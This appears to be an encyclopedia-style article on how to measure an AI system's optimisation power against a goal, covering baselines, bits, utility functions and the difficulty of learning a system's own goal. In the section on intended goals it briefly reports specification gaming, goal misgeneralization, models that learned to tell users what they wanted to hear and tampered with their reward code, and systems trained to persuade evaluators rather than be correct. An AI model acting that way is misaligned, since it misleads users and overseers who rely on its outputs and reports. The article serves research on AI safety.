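# Optimisation power measured against an agent's own goal, and the problem of eliciting that goal

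## What an optimiser is, and what it means for it to have a goal

Optimisation power is a measure of how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence safety use it to discuss how capable a system is without first explaining how it works inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, measured it by how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would be without the system. Judging whether an outcome is at least as good requires a goal. The makers' goal is enough for a tool that does what they want, but measuring an unsafe system requires the goal it actually pursues, which nobody wrote down and nobody can read directly from the machine.

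### Outcomes, preferences and bits

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a robot that has to move a mug from one place to another without breaking it. An *outcome* is one way things could end up, in as much detail as anybody cares about. Suppose there are four: the mug lies in pieces on the floor, it is still on the table, it stands chipped on the shelf, or it stands whole on the shelf. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better, as this list does, but doesn't measure how much better one is than another.

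An ordering of outcomes is not enough once there is risk. Whether the robot should leave the mug on the table or attempt a delivery with even odds of perfect success and a smash depends on how much better one outcome is than another. A *utility function* represents these differences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it assigns each consequence a value, with higher values for consequences the individual prefers. The agent compares gambles by their expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability. We can therefore work out an agent's utilities from its preferences over gambles. Suppose the smashed mug has utility 0 and the whole mug on the shelf has utility 1. We vary the odds that a delivery succeeds rather than smashing the mug until the agent is indifferent between trying and leaving the mug alone. If that happens at a 60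 per cent chance of success, the mug on the table has utility 0.6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences over gambles obey four axioms has a utility function of this kind.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary choices, so preferences fix a utility function only up to shift and positive scaling. If we replace *u* with *v = au + b*, where *a* is positive, the expected value of every gamble changes from E[*u*] to *a*E[*u*] + *b*, and the gambles keep their ranking. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Squaring the utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order (1, 0.36, 0) but reverses the choice in our example, because the even-odds gamble still scores 0.5, which lost to 0.6 but beats 0.36.

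A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do based on what it has observed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that navigates a grid towards a goal square. For each square, the model's policy gives the probabilities of moving up, down, left and right.

The *baseline* is the probability distribution over outcomes if the system were absent or did nothing. With no robot in the kitchen, the mug stays on the table with probability 3/4, falls and breaks with probability 1/8, or is put on the shelf by somebody, either whole (1/16) or chipped (1/16). *Bits* express these probabilities on an additive scale. An event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, one for each halving of the probability, so a whole mug on the shelf carries 4 bits and a broken one carries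 3. *KL divergence* compares entire distributions. If *P* is the distribution with the robot at work and *Q* is the baseline, the KL divergence is the sum over outcomes of *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*). It is 4 bits for a robot that always puts the mug on the shelf whole, about 1.2 bits for one that does so half the time and otherwise leaves the mug on the table, and 0 for one that does nothing. It is 3 bits for a robot that always smashes the mug, because KL divergence measures how much the distribution changes, whether the change is good or bad.

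The *description complexity* of an object, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print a thousand alternating zeros and ones, but a list of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list. Goals and policies have description complexities too. The goal "put mugs on shelves" is short, while a policy written as a table of arm movements for every possible kitchen is enormous, even if the two lead to the same behaviour in every kitchen anyone has tried.

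### Optimisers and agents

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines an optimising system as one that tends to reach a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition because it comes to rest at the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if nudged.

A bottle cap is a harder case. It is not an optimiser by Flint's definition, although a measure based on improbability alone might credit it with many bits of optimisation. The cap stops water from spilling when a full bottle is tipped on its side, but it can't bring back water that has already been poured out. The water ends up in the bottle only if it started there, so the cap doesn't work from a wide set of starting points or recover from disturbance, as the definition requires.

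A person building a house passes easily. The timber can lie in any of countless arrangements at the start, and if a storm flattens a wall the builder puts it up again. What has the property, strictly, is the builder together with the timber and the site. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a short guide to terms from a research group that studies the theory of agents, therefore uses "optimising system" for the whole and keeps "optimiser" for a particular region of it, where there is one, to which the steering can be traced. In the house there plainly is such a region. In the valley the slope, the ball and gravity do the work jointly. The difference shows when one wants another result: hand the builder a new plan and a different house goes up, whereas moving the ball's resting place means digging a new valley. (Dovetail also reserves "optimisation power" for optimisation per unit of time, as in physics,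 while Yudkowsky's measure counts the total improbability, however long the process took.)

Neither the ball nor its valley is an agent. Dovetail says the difference is that agents are "trying" to make the relevant changes. The quotation marks are in the original, and the difficulty lies in saying what the word means. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replaces it with a list of abilities that a system can have to different degrees. An agent in his sense models itself as part of the world, considers many possible plans, and judges them by the outcomes they would produce. Its choices respond to effects that are distant in space or time, its parts work towards one plan, and it revises the plan when circumstances change. A satellite navigator that reroutes around a traffic jam has some of these abilities to a small degree, while a pocket calculator has none.

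### The intended goal, the training objective and the own goal

Engineers mostly shape a modern AI system's behaviour by defining a score, rather than by writing the behaviour by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the system until it scores well. At least three different things can be called the goal of such a system.

In the mug example, the designers' *intended goal* is an intact mug on the shelf. They train the robot with a camera that awards a point whenever a mug stands on the shelf. The camera cannot detect chips, so any mug on the shelf, chipped or not, satisfies the *training objective*. Suppose the shelf is under the window in every training kitchen, and training produces a robot whose *own goal* is to carry mugs to whatever is under the window. In a new kitchen, where the shelf is by the door and the sink is under the window, the robot competently places a chipped mug in the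 sink. This achieves the robot's own goal, but neither the training objective nor the intended goal.

The gap between the intended goal and the training objective is the more familiar problem. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call behaviour that exploits this gap specification gaming. They compare it to a student who copies another student's homework because the reward is for right answers rather than learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

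The gap between an agent's training objective and its own goal took longer to demonstrate. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that, so the intended goal matched the training objective, but the agent's own goal still differed. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues see the same pattern in human evolution, which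 selected for descendants but produced creatures that care more about food and love.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two reasons an agent can end up with the wrong goal. The specification can be wrong, or it can be correct but incomplete, leaving open several goals that agree on the training data. Both can happen in one system. For example, the paper describes models that learned small cheats in training, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to tamper with the code of their own reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that either fault alone can produce an agent with the wrong goal, so even an agent trained on a perfect objective could have the wrong goal.

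Rudner and Toner draw a similar threefold division, but its third part is the system's behaviour rather than its goal. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system is observed to do). The same behaviour can come from different goals. If the robot drops the mug, it may have been trying to put it on the shelf and been clumsy, or it may have been trying to drop it on the floor, and the revealed specification is the same in both cases. The CoinRun result is persuasive evidence of the agent's goal because the agent was plainly not clumsy.

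### What having a goal could mean

So far we have treated a system's "own goal" as an ordinary fact about it, like its weight. Ngo compares three accounts of what kind of fact it could be and is dissatisfied with all of them.

On the most formal account, a system has a goal if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports this account, and a utility function is the kind of object that a measure of optimisation power needs. Ngo objects that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can predict almost nothing about what a system will do from the fact that it has one.

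The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a looser account, the *intentional stance*, in which a system has a goal if treating it as having beliefs and desires is a good way to explain and predict what it does. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* shows why those predictions need to hold in new situations, using two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, while the other looks its move up in a giant table. If the rules are reversed, so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second plays to lose. Assuming that each program has the goal of winning therefore correctly predicts how the first will play under the new rules, but not the second.

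Ngo objects that the stance works only if one already has a fair idea which goals are likely. We have such an idea for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations, so an observer can assume the desire and infer the belief from the action. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain, and one action cannot determine both. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that it is unclear how specifically to describe a goal, since a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and only indicates how well a chosen formal model fits the system. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends Dennett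 against the suspicion that all this is mere talk, arguing that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that it really is an agent. The argument has some force, but it bears only on whether a system has goals at all, and measuring the system's power also requires knowing which goals it has.

The remaining account, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimiser by its internal workings, and more narrowly than Flint does. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Ngo finds this promising because the other two accounts are hard to apply to a system that is trying to do something and doing it badly, and its internal workings might show what it was trying to do. But he objects that nobody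 can say what "explicitly represented" means, given that it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He adds that the definition does not distinguish a planner from a blind procedure that improves a solution by small local steps. The CoinRun agents are a further reason for caution. They had two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how well things were going. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it is unclear which of them held the agent's goal.

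For a dangerous system, the internal account would be the most useful of the three, because it is the only one that might distinguish a failed attempt at one goal from a successful attempt at another. It is also the least developed. Arghal and colleagues write that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and one of their tests shows why observing behaviour is not enough. They put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model, told only to reach the goal square, picked up the key in 17 per cent of its runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Getting the key may have been a minor goal for the model, or the key may only have distracted it.

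The measured optimisation power depends on which preference ordering we use. If the robot smashes the mug, it has shown no optimisation power on the designers' ordering, because every possible outcome is at least as good as a smashed mug. On an ordering that ranks breakage highest, the same smash shows 3 bits. To measure optimisation power, we therefore have to decide whose goal to use and, if it is the robot's own, find a way to learn what that goal is.

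## Measuring optimisation power against a given preference ordering

Suppose we know the goal, and it comes as a preference ordering. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how to get a number from it in two posts of 2008, *Optimization* (not Dovetail's guide of the same name) and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Besides the ordering, the calculation needs a baseline and the outcome that the system reached. We find every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one reached, add up their baseline probabilities, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the sum. For an outcome *x*,

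OP(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(an outcome at least as good as *x*),

where *P* is the baseline.

If eight outcomes are equally likely, the probability of getting the second best or better is 2/8. The negative base-2 logarithm of 1/4 is 2, so a system that brings about the second-best outcome has shown 2 bits of optimisation power. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the fourth best 1 and the worst 0. The same calculation works when the probabilities are unequal. In the kitchen of the previous section, a whole mug on the shelf scores 4 bits, a chipped one 3, a mug still on the table 0.19 and a smashed one 0.

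Doing nothing scores above zero on average, because the baseline sometimes produces a good outcome. If we draw one of the eight outcomes at random, the possible scores are 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0, and their average is about 1.09 bits. This average approaches 1.44 bits as the number of equally likely outcomes grows. A machine that always produced the fifth best of the eight would score 0.68 bits, which is worse than having no machine. To compare a system with its absence, we therefore have to subtract the baseline's average from the system's score.

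*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to build a mathematical theory on Yudkowsky's idea, averages the bits over an action's possible outcomes when the result is uncertain. A robot that shelves the mug intact half the time, and otherwise leaves it on the table, averages about 2.1 bits, compared with about 0.58 for an empty kitchen.

### What the number is for

Yudkowsky interprets the number as how surprised we should be by a result this good if we believed that no optimiser was present. His example is a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any of the ways to arrange a Corolla's atoms would make a vehicle, let alone one that a driver would like as much, so the car is overwhelming evidence that something other than chance arranged them. This holds even though the same atoms could make a faster and safer car, because those better arrangements are also a tiny fraction of all the possible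 ones.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found a flaw in using this number as evidence of an optimiser. To decide whether an optimiser was at work, we should compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without one, but the formula gives only the probability of doing at least this well without one. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, and statisticians know the same mistake from p-values. A small p-value shows that the data fit one hypothesis badly, but not that they fit another well.

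A high score can also have a dull explanation. Thirty heads in a row score 30 bits if we rank heads above tails and take a fair coin as the baseline, but Yudkowsky remarks that with a coin that always lands heads there is no need to suppose that it wants to. Talk of optimisation becomes useful, in his view, when we can predict the result without being able to predict the steps. An amateur who plays the chess computer Deep Blue cannot foresee its moves but can foresee that he will lose. (Yudkowsky also suggested using some of the evidence to infer an unknown ordering, but here the ordering is given.)

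Because the measure is logarithmic, the scores for independent achievements add up. If a system hits a target of probability 1/4 in one process and a target of probability 1/8 in an unconnected one, the probability of hitting both by chance is 1/32, so 2 bits and 3 bits make 5. The scores add this way only if "at least as good" for a joint result means at least as good in both processes. Suppose a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes in each of two unconnected tasks. Of the 64 possible pairs, 4 are at least as good on both tasks, which gives the expected 4 bits. But if the system's goal is the sum of the two ranks, a best result on one task makes up for a third best on the other, so 6 pairs are at least as good and the score falls to 3.4 bits.

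If we add up scores, a machine can raise its total by repeating the same work. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight positions scores 3 bits. If we scramble the puzzle and the machine solves it again, its total rises to 6 bits, though it is no stronger than before. An average per puzzle avoids this, as does a rate per unit of time like Dovetail's.

### The world without the optimiser

For a finite set of outcomes, Yudkowsky allows the simplest baseline, which counts every outcome equally. This baseline can make anything look powerful. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests ranking "the laws of physics hold" first and a vast number of ways of breaking them below it. A world in which nothing unusual happens then scores highly, because it ranks above almost every other outcome. Less contrived cases have the same problem. An agent that has to print a whole number, and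 prefers small ones, will print 0. This scores 33 bits with a ten-digit printer and 66 with a twenty-digit printer, although printing 0 is just as easy on both. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses a default distribution, which describes what we would expect if we did not act. The laws of physics then score nothing, because they would have held anyway.

Defining the world "without" the optimiser is harder. Alex Altair, who studies the theory of agents, raised this problem in 2012. "Without" could mean that the system's matter is gone, that the matter is there but idle (and we would then have to define "idle"), or that the system never existed. We can at least imagine an answer for a program sealed in a box. It is unclear what we should remove in the case of natural selection, or of a forest fire, which Altair also counts as an optimiser because it reliably turns forests into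 burnt forests.

One proposed baseline keeps the system in place and replaces its output with random noise. If a program can affect the world only through a network cable, we treat every possible signal down the cable as equally likely. This separates the quality of a system's choices from its physical abilities. Paralysis doesn't make a person less intelligent, and the noise baseline compares a paralysed person's choices only with other signals from the same brain. Altair objected that noise is often much worse than inaction. A car whose controls move at random will hit things, while a car with no driver stays still, so a parked car measured against noise would appear to be carefully driven.

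The descriptions of outcomes must also leave out the optimiser. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noticed in the same year that a complete description of how the world ends up includes whether the optimiser is in it. "A whole mug on the shelf and a robot beside it" has probability zero in a kitchen with no robot, so if the ordering ranks it above everything that can happen without the robot, reaching it scores infinitely many bits. We have to describe outcomes coarsely enough that the same ones can occur with and without the robot. This is easy for a robot that only handles mugs, but harder for a system that changes much of the world around it.

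Abram Demski, another researcher on agents, argues that we must locate the agent before we can construct the baseline. He takes an example from Yudkowsky, who imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure the driver's power, we might imagine the car turning at random at every junction. But the passenger's real beliefs do not supply this baseline, because he trusts the driver and so expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns next. To construct the baseline, he has to forget the driver's competence while remembering the streets, the traffic and the car. Demski grants that this is often easy, but he suspects that any written procedure for it would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, the measure could be used to check an agent we had already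 found, but not to find one.

One reply to Demski is that people do this kind of forgetting all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, we compare what they do with what we imagine a typical person would do in the same situation. That is true, but using a typical person as the baseline instead of random action changes the measured optimisation power. A driver who beats random turning by many bits may beat the typical driver by hardly any.

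The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* contains a more practical answer. Suppose a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a tidying robot. A robot that tidies it has shown 11 bits of optimisation power. A sceptic objected that this power would disappear as we learned more about the robot, because someone who knew exactly what it would do would not be surprised by the result. The reply was that the 11 bits depend on our uncertainty about the room without the robot, which knowing everything about the robot does not change. Anyone who prefers not to rely on counterfactuals can run a controlled experiment, in which they mess up the room, record what happens with the robot, then restore the same mess and record what happens without it.

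For a machine with an off switch and a room that we can restore, this settles the baseline, but the number of trials needed grows quickly. An event with a probability of 1 in 2,048 occurs about once in two thousand trials without the robot, and each further bit doubles that number. Nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection. Yudkowsky concedes that we cannot calculate exact values outside small, formal problems, and he offers the formula as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

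### Time, computation and difficulty

The formula leaves out how long the system took and how much computing it used. Tim Tyler, a critic of the measure, complained under *Measuring Optimization Power* that it omits the number of trials, a common way to judge an optimisation method. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if resources do not count, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which means trying everything and keeping the best. In that post, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. By this standard, natural selection is powerful but stupid. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it needed an ecosystem of millions of species to do it, while engineers get their results with vastly less time and material.

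Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asked whether anybody had an agreed and fully defined measure, and much of the discussion was about resources. Armstrong argued that the measure already includes them because it scores the outcome that the system achieves. An AI that will be destroyed in a year, and spends that year on an exhaustive search it cannot finish, achieves nothing and scores zero (strictly, whatever the baseline delivers). A critic in the discussion conceded that the objection from exhaustive search was largely ineffectual, but held that the resources must still be specified. Otherwise the measure is not well defined, because exhaustive search scores differently when run for ten minutes than for ten years. Armstrong saw no problem in this as long as the score belongs to a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm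 in the abstract.

Armstrong is right about what the formula measures, but his answer has drawbacks. He accepted elsewhere that on this measure an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. The score also applies to the system as it stands, so we can learn little from it about what the same program would do with a thousand times the hardware.

That limitation matters for Sebastian Benthall's complaint in *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014). Benthall wanted to think formally about the risks of AI but found no definition of optimisation power in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The closest passage relates it to the rate of change and to "recalcitrance", roughly how strongly a system resists improvement, and Benthall thought those terms just as vague. Yudkowsky's post did not satisfy him either. He read it as showing only how to infer the presence of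 an optimiser, as one would infer anything else from evidence, which does not help anyone judge the pace of AI development. He also found it notable that the discussion never mentioned computational complexity, the theory of how much computation a problem requires, although informal talk of optimisation power is mostly about speed and the capacity to compute.

The measure yields a definite number once we choose an ordering and a baseline, so Benthall goes too far in treating it as nothing but inference. He is right that we can't infer anything about the pace of progress from that number. Armstrong replied under the post that optimisation power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", provided nobody takes it too literally.

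A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* shows that, without complexity, the measure ignores how hard a task is to compute. Suppose one task is to subtract one number from another, and a second is to choose which variables in a logical formula to make true so that the whole formula is true. We can set the tasks up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both, say 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Success in either task then scores 100 bits. The measure therefore gives a pocket calculator that does the subtraction the same score as a machine that solves long formulas quickly, even though no known method for solving the formulas is sure to stay fast as they get longer.

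A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises the same worry without any mathematics, using an example with two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by your own standards, and the other gets you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet the best world can score far higher, depending on the baseline. If we compare your choice with a coin toss between the buttons, the best world scores one bit. If we compare it with a world in which nobody presses anything, it scores a vast number of bits, because the best possible world almost never comes about by itself. The commenter considers whether a baseline that takes account of the surroundings would help, so that a taco scores fewer bits in Berkeley than in a desert. But working out that baseline requires working out what makes some things easier to get than others, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

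In the comments on his own post, Yudkowsky replies that he never meant to measure effort, because effort depends on who is searching. A problem that is routine for one mind may be hard for another. He rejects the argument that a known solution means no optimisation was needed, because it would imply that playing draughts needs none, since a program can play it provably correctly. He also says that humans are less impressed by an "obvious" solution because they treat it as probable, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. A measure of impressiveness would therefore need a good deal of detail about how humans think.

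This answers the complaint that a feat looks easy to us. It is less convincing about subtraction and logical formulas, where the difference is in how the work grows with the size of the problem, for every known method and not just for human minds. Another comment on the post draws a useful distinction between *power*, the effect a mind has on the world, and *effort*, the resources used in the search that produced that effect. Yudkowsky's bits measure power in this sense, which is the more urgent quantity for the people affected. He says in *Optimization* that if an AI wipes out humanity, it does not help the dead that somebody called it mechanical and "not really intelligent".

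### What an ordering leaves out

Armstrong also pointed out in 2012 that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI is nothing to fear. Suppose results have values from 0 to 1 and half of all results are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach that half, and the next hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. Some commenters saw no flaw in this, since it only shows that the problem is easy to solve almost perfectly. But describing the situation requires saying how much better one result is than another, which takes a utility function.

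*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that an ordering is not enough even to decide which of two systems optimises better, partly because outcomes change over time. Suppose one robot has the kitchen spotless at noon and then lets it get messy, while another keeps it fairly tidy all day. Which robot is the better optimiser depends on when we look. We cannot average their ranks over the day, because an ordering does not measure how much better one state is than another. We could compare their best moments, which favours the first robot, or their worst moments, which favours the second, but the ordering gives no reason to choose either method. We also cannot require that the kitchen never get worse from one moment to the next, because that would rule out a robot that empties the cupboards to rearrange them.

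Altair replied that one should never add up over time, because only the later state matters. If an agent cares that the kitchen was tidy this morning, its memory of the morning is part of this evening's state, and the ordering can take that into account. This reply works if the world we are ranking includes the agent's mind. But when we compare different agents in the same kitchen, we usually rank only the states of the kitchen, which don't include the agent's memory.

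A preference ordering alone cannot compare an agent that has even odds of reaching the best or third-best outcome with one that always reaches the second best. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers using bits of optimisation power as values, since we can average bits, but observes that this turns the problem into maximising a numerical reward, so the measure is no longer purely ordinal.

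It also produces strange rankings. With eight equally likely outcomes, the gambling agent averages 2.2 bits and the steady one scores 2. Suppose only the baseline changes, so that the best and second best outcomes each keep their probability of 1/8 but the third best now has a probability of 1/2. The third best then scores 0.4 bits instead of 1.4, and the gambler's average drops to 1.7. The steady agent still scores 2, so it now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed its behaviour or preferences. The bits depend on how rare an outcome would have been, which may be unrelated to how much the agent cares about it.

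In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair defends orderings by separating optimisers from agents. An agent needs a utility function because it has to choose between actions with uncertain results. Natural selection makes no such choice, since mutations arise at random and some of the organisms die. Altair argues that an ordering is enough to describe a process that only moves the world up that ordering. This is a fair account of natural selection, but anyone judging which of two processes with uncertain results is the stronger optimiser has to compare gambles, even if neither process has to choose between them.

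## Measuring optimisation power against a utility function

Suppose there are three outcomes, equally likely without the optimiser, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A steady system always brings about the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. A gambling system brings about the worst outcome half the time and the best outcome otherwise, so its expected utility is 2. Yudkowsky measures optimisation power as the negative logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well without the optimiser. The steady system scores −log₂(2/3), about 0.58 bits, while the gambling system averages half of log₂ 3, about 0.79 bits, despite its lower expected utility.

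This looks worse against the baseline in which neither system acts, where the expected utility is about 2.33 and the average score is 0.72 bits. The steady system raises expected utility but lowers the average score, while the gambler does the opposite, so anyone with these preferences should want to switch on the steady system despite its lower score.

Altair described a related problem in 2012. Two optimisers reach outcomes of equal utility, and the baseline probability of doing at least as well is the same for both. But the outcomes the first optimiser misses are only slightly better than the one it gets, while those the second misses are enormously better. The first seems more impressive, yet a measure based only on the preference ordering gives them equal scores.

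### Attempts to count utilities

Altair wanted a measure that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimisers to use their gains to make further gains. Dividing the rate of change of expected utility by expected utility itself gives exponential growth, but it gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative and falling, because a negative divided by a negative is positive. He therefore tentatively divided by the absolute value. For a single intervention, the corresponding formula is

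(E[*u*] with the optimiser − E[*u*] at baseline) / |E[*u*] at baseline|.

The steady system scores 0.29 and the gambler −0.14, which is the right order. But if we add 100 to all three utilities, which changes no preferences, the steady system's score drops below 0.01. Altair saw that his measure needed a natural zero and suggested that there is one, because an optimiser with no resources cannot do anything. He added that nobody would give a stubbed toe a utility of 1,000,000 and a new car 1,002,000. A commenter replied that stubbing a toe is bad compared with not stubbing it, which does not tell us where zero is for the whole utility function. The commenter also thought Altair had confused the utility of the present state with the resources for improving later ones. Both replies seem right, since two agents with no resources need not have the same utility.

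*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a measure intended to stay closer to Yudkowsky's formula. It replaces the share of baseline probability on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from those outcomes. It measures every utility from the worst outcome, so that the share doesn't depend on the choice of zero point. In our example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together supply all of it, so reaching the middle one scores 0. The gambler therefore still scores higher than the steady system, 0.40 bits to 0.

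The measure also depends on outcomes that never happen. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with utility −1,000, which has probability zero with or without the optimiser. Measured from this new worst outcome, the other three are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, which are almost the same. The score rises to 1.58 bits for the best outcome and 0.58 for the middle one, almost exactly what Yudkowsky's formula gives. (The score rises under the post's own formula, although the post claims that such an addition can make it arbitrarily low.) Adding one very bad outcome that never occurs can therefore remove almost all the information about utilities that the measure was meant to include. Measuring utilities from the baseline's average instead fails because the gains and losses cancel, so the formula divides by zero.

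John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utilities and bits in a different way. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. The best code for a probability distribution *m* uses −log₂ *m*(*x*) bits to describe outcome *x*. Wentworth makes *m*(*x*) proportional to 2 to the power *u*(*x*), so that *m* represents what the optimiser wants rather than what anybody expects. Desirable outcomes then have short descriptions, and raising expected utility is the same as shortening the average description.

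In our example, *m* assigns the outcomes probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, so their descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The average description length is 2.31 bits at baseline, 1.64 for the steady system and 2.64 for the gambler. The steady system therefore saves 0.67 bits, which equals its gain in expected utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that this makes the saving unsuitable as a measure of optimisation power. If we multiply all the utilities by ten, the preferences stay the same but the saving becomes 6.7 bits. Wentworth likewise notes that the construction gives each utility function a family of matching distributions, one for each choice of scale.

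The average description length is the entropy of the outcome (how unpredictable it is) plus the KL divergence of the actual distribution from *m*. Because of the equivalence, maximising utility when the entropy is fixed means bringing the actual distribution as close to *m* as possible. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Matt MacDermott, a co-author of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, observes that the neuroscientist Karl Friston already represents preferences as probabilities in this way.

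Another commenter there doubts that bits can track utility at all. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and somebody likes three quarters of them. Confining the world to the states they like saves only 0.42 bits, however much they prefer those states to the rest. Wentworth considers this an advantage, because such a person is easy to satisfy and satisfying them leaves many states open to other agents. In his view, a gain in utility has no absolute size to compare with the bits saved. His argument is a good reason to measure how small a target is, but Yudkowsky's formula already does that without using utilities.

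### Six requirements and what satisfies them

After these failures, MacDermott and his co-author, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, wrote down what a satisfactory measure would have to do. Let *p* be the baseline and *q* the distribution over outcomes with the optimiser at work, and suppose that there are finitely many outcomes. Their 2023 list has six formal requirements for the score OP(*p*, *q*, *u*):

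1. *Continuity*: the score never jumps when *p*, *q* or *u* changes gradually.
2. *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying *u* by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. *Invariance under translation*: adding a constant to *u* leaves the score unchanged.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: if E[*u*] is the same under *q* as under *p*, the score is 0.
5. *Strict monotonicity*: if E[*u*] is higher under *q* than under another distribution *r*, then *q* scores higher than *r*.
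6. *Convex-linearity*: if we get *q* with probability *λ* and *r* otherwise, the score is *λ* OP(*p*, *q*, *u*) + (1 − *λ*) OP(*p*, *r*, *u*).

The two invariance requirements are there because preferences fix a utility function only up to shift and positive scaling. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) imposes both on its own measure for the same reason. Convex-linearity means we can score each outcome separately and then take the average, as Yudkowsky's measure does. His measure also satisfies both invariance requirements, but it fails the other three. For instance, if the middle outcome in our example gradually improves until it is as good as the best, the score for the best outcome suddenly drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58. Altair's formula fails only invariance under translation.

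A commenter objected to the fourth and fifth requirements. Somebody who wants to maximise their income might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it. The commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimisation when it is harder. One answer in the discussion was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, which amounts to choosing a measure that excludes difficulty. Another was that a person who achieves something they value highly probably had many options. This answer is weak, since a lottery winner may have had very few.

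Given that decision, the six requirements leave very little choice. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1 states that a measure satisfies all six if and only if

OP(*p*, *q*, *u*) = E[*v*] under *q*,

where *v* is a utility function equivalent to *u*, shifted so that its expected value under *p* is zero. The scale of *v* can depend on *p* and *u*, as long as it does so continuously. In other words, the measure is just expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit.

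The proof starts from convex-linearity, which makes the score of a distribution the average of the scores of its outcomes. Let *f*(*x*) be the score for getting outcome *x* with certainty. By the two invariance requirements, *f* does not depend on which of the equivalent versions of *u* we started from. Since *f* assigns a number to each outcome, it is itself a utility function. Strict monotonicity means that the average of *f* ranks all distributions in the same order as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in shift and positive scaling, so *f* = *au* + *b* with *a* positive. The fourth requirement, that the baseline score zero, then fixes *b* and leaves only the unit, *a*, open. Conversely, it is easy to check that any measure of this form satisfies the requirements.

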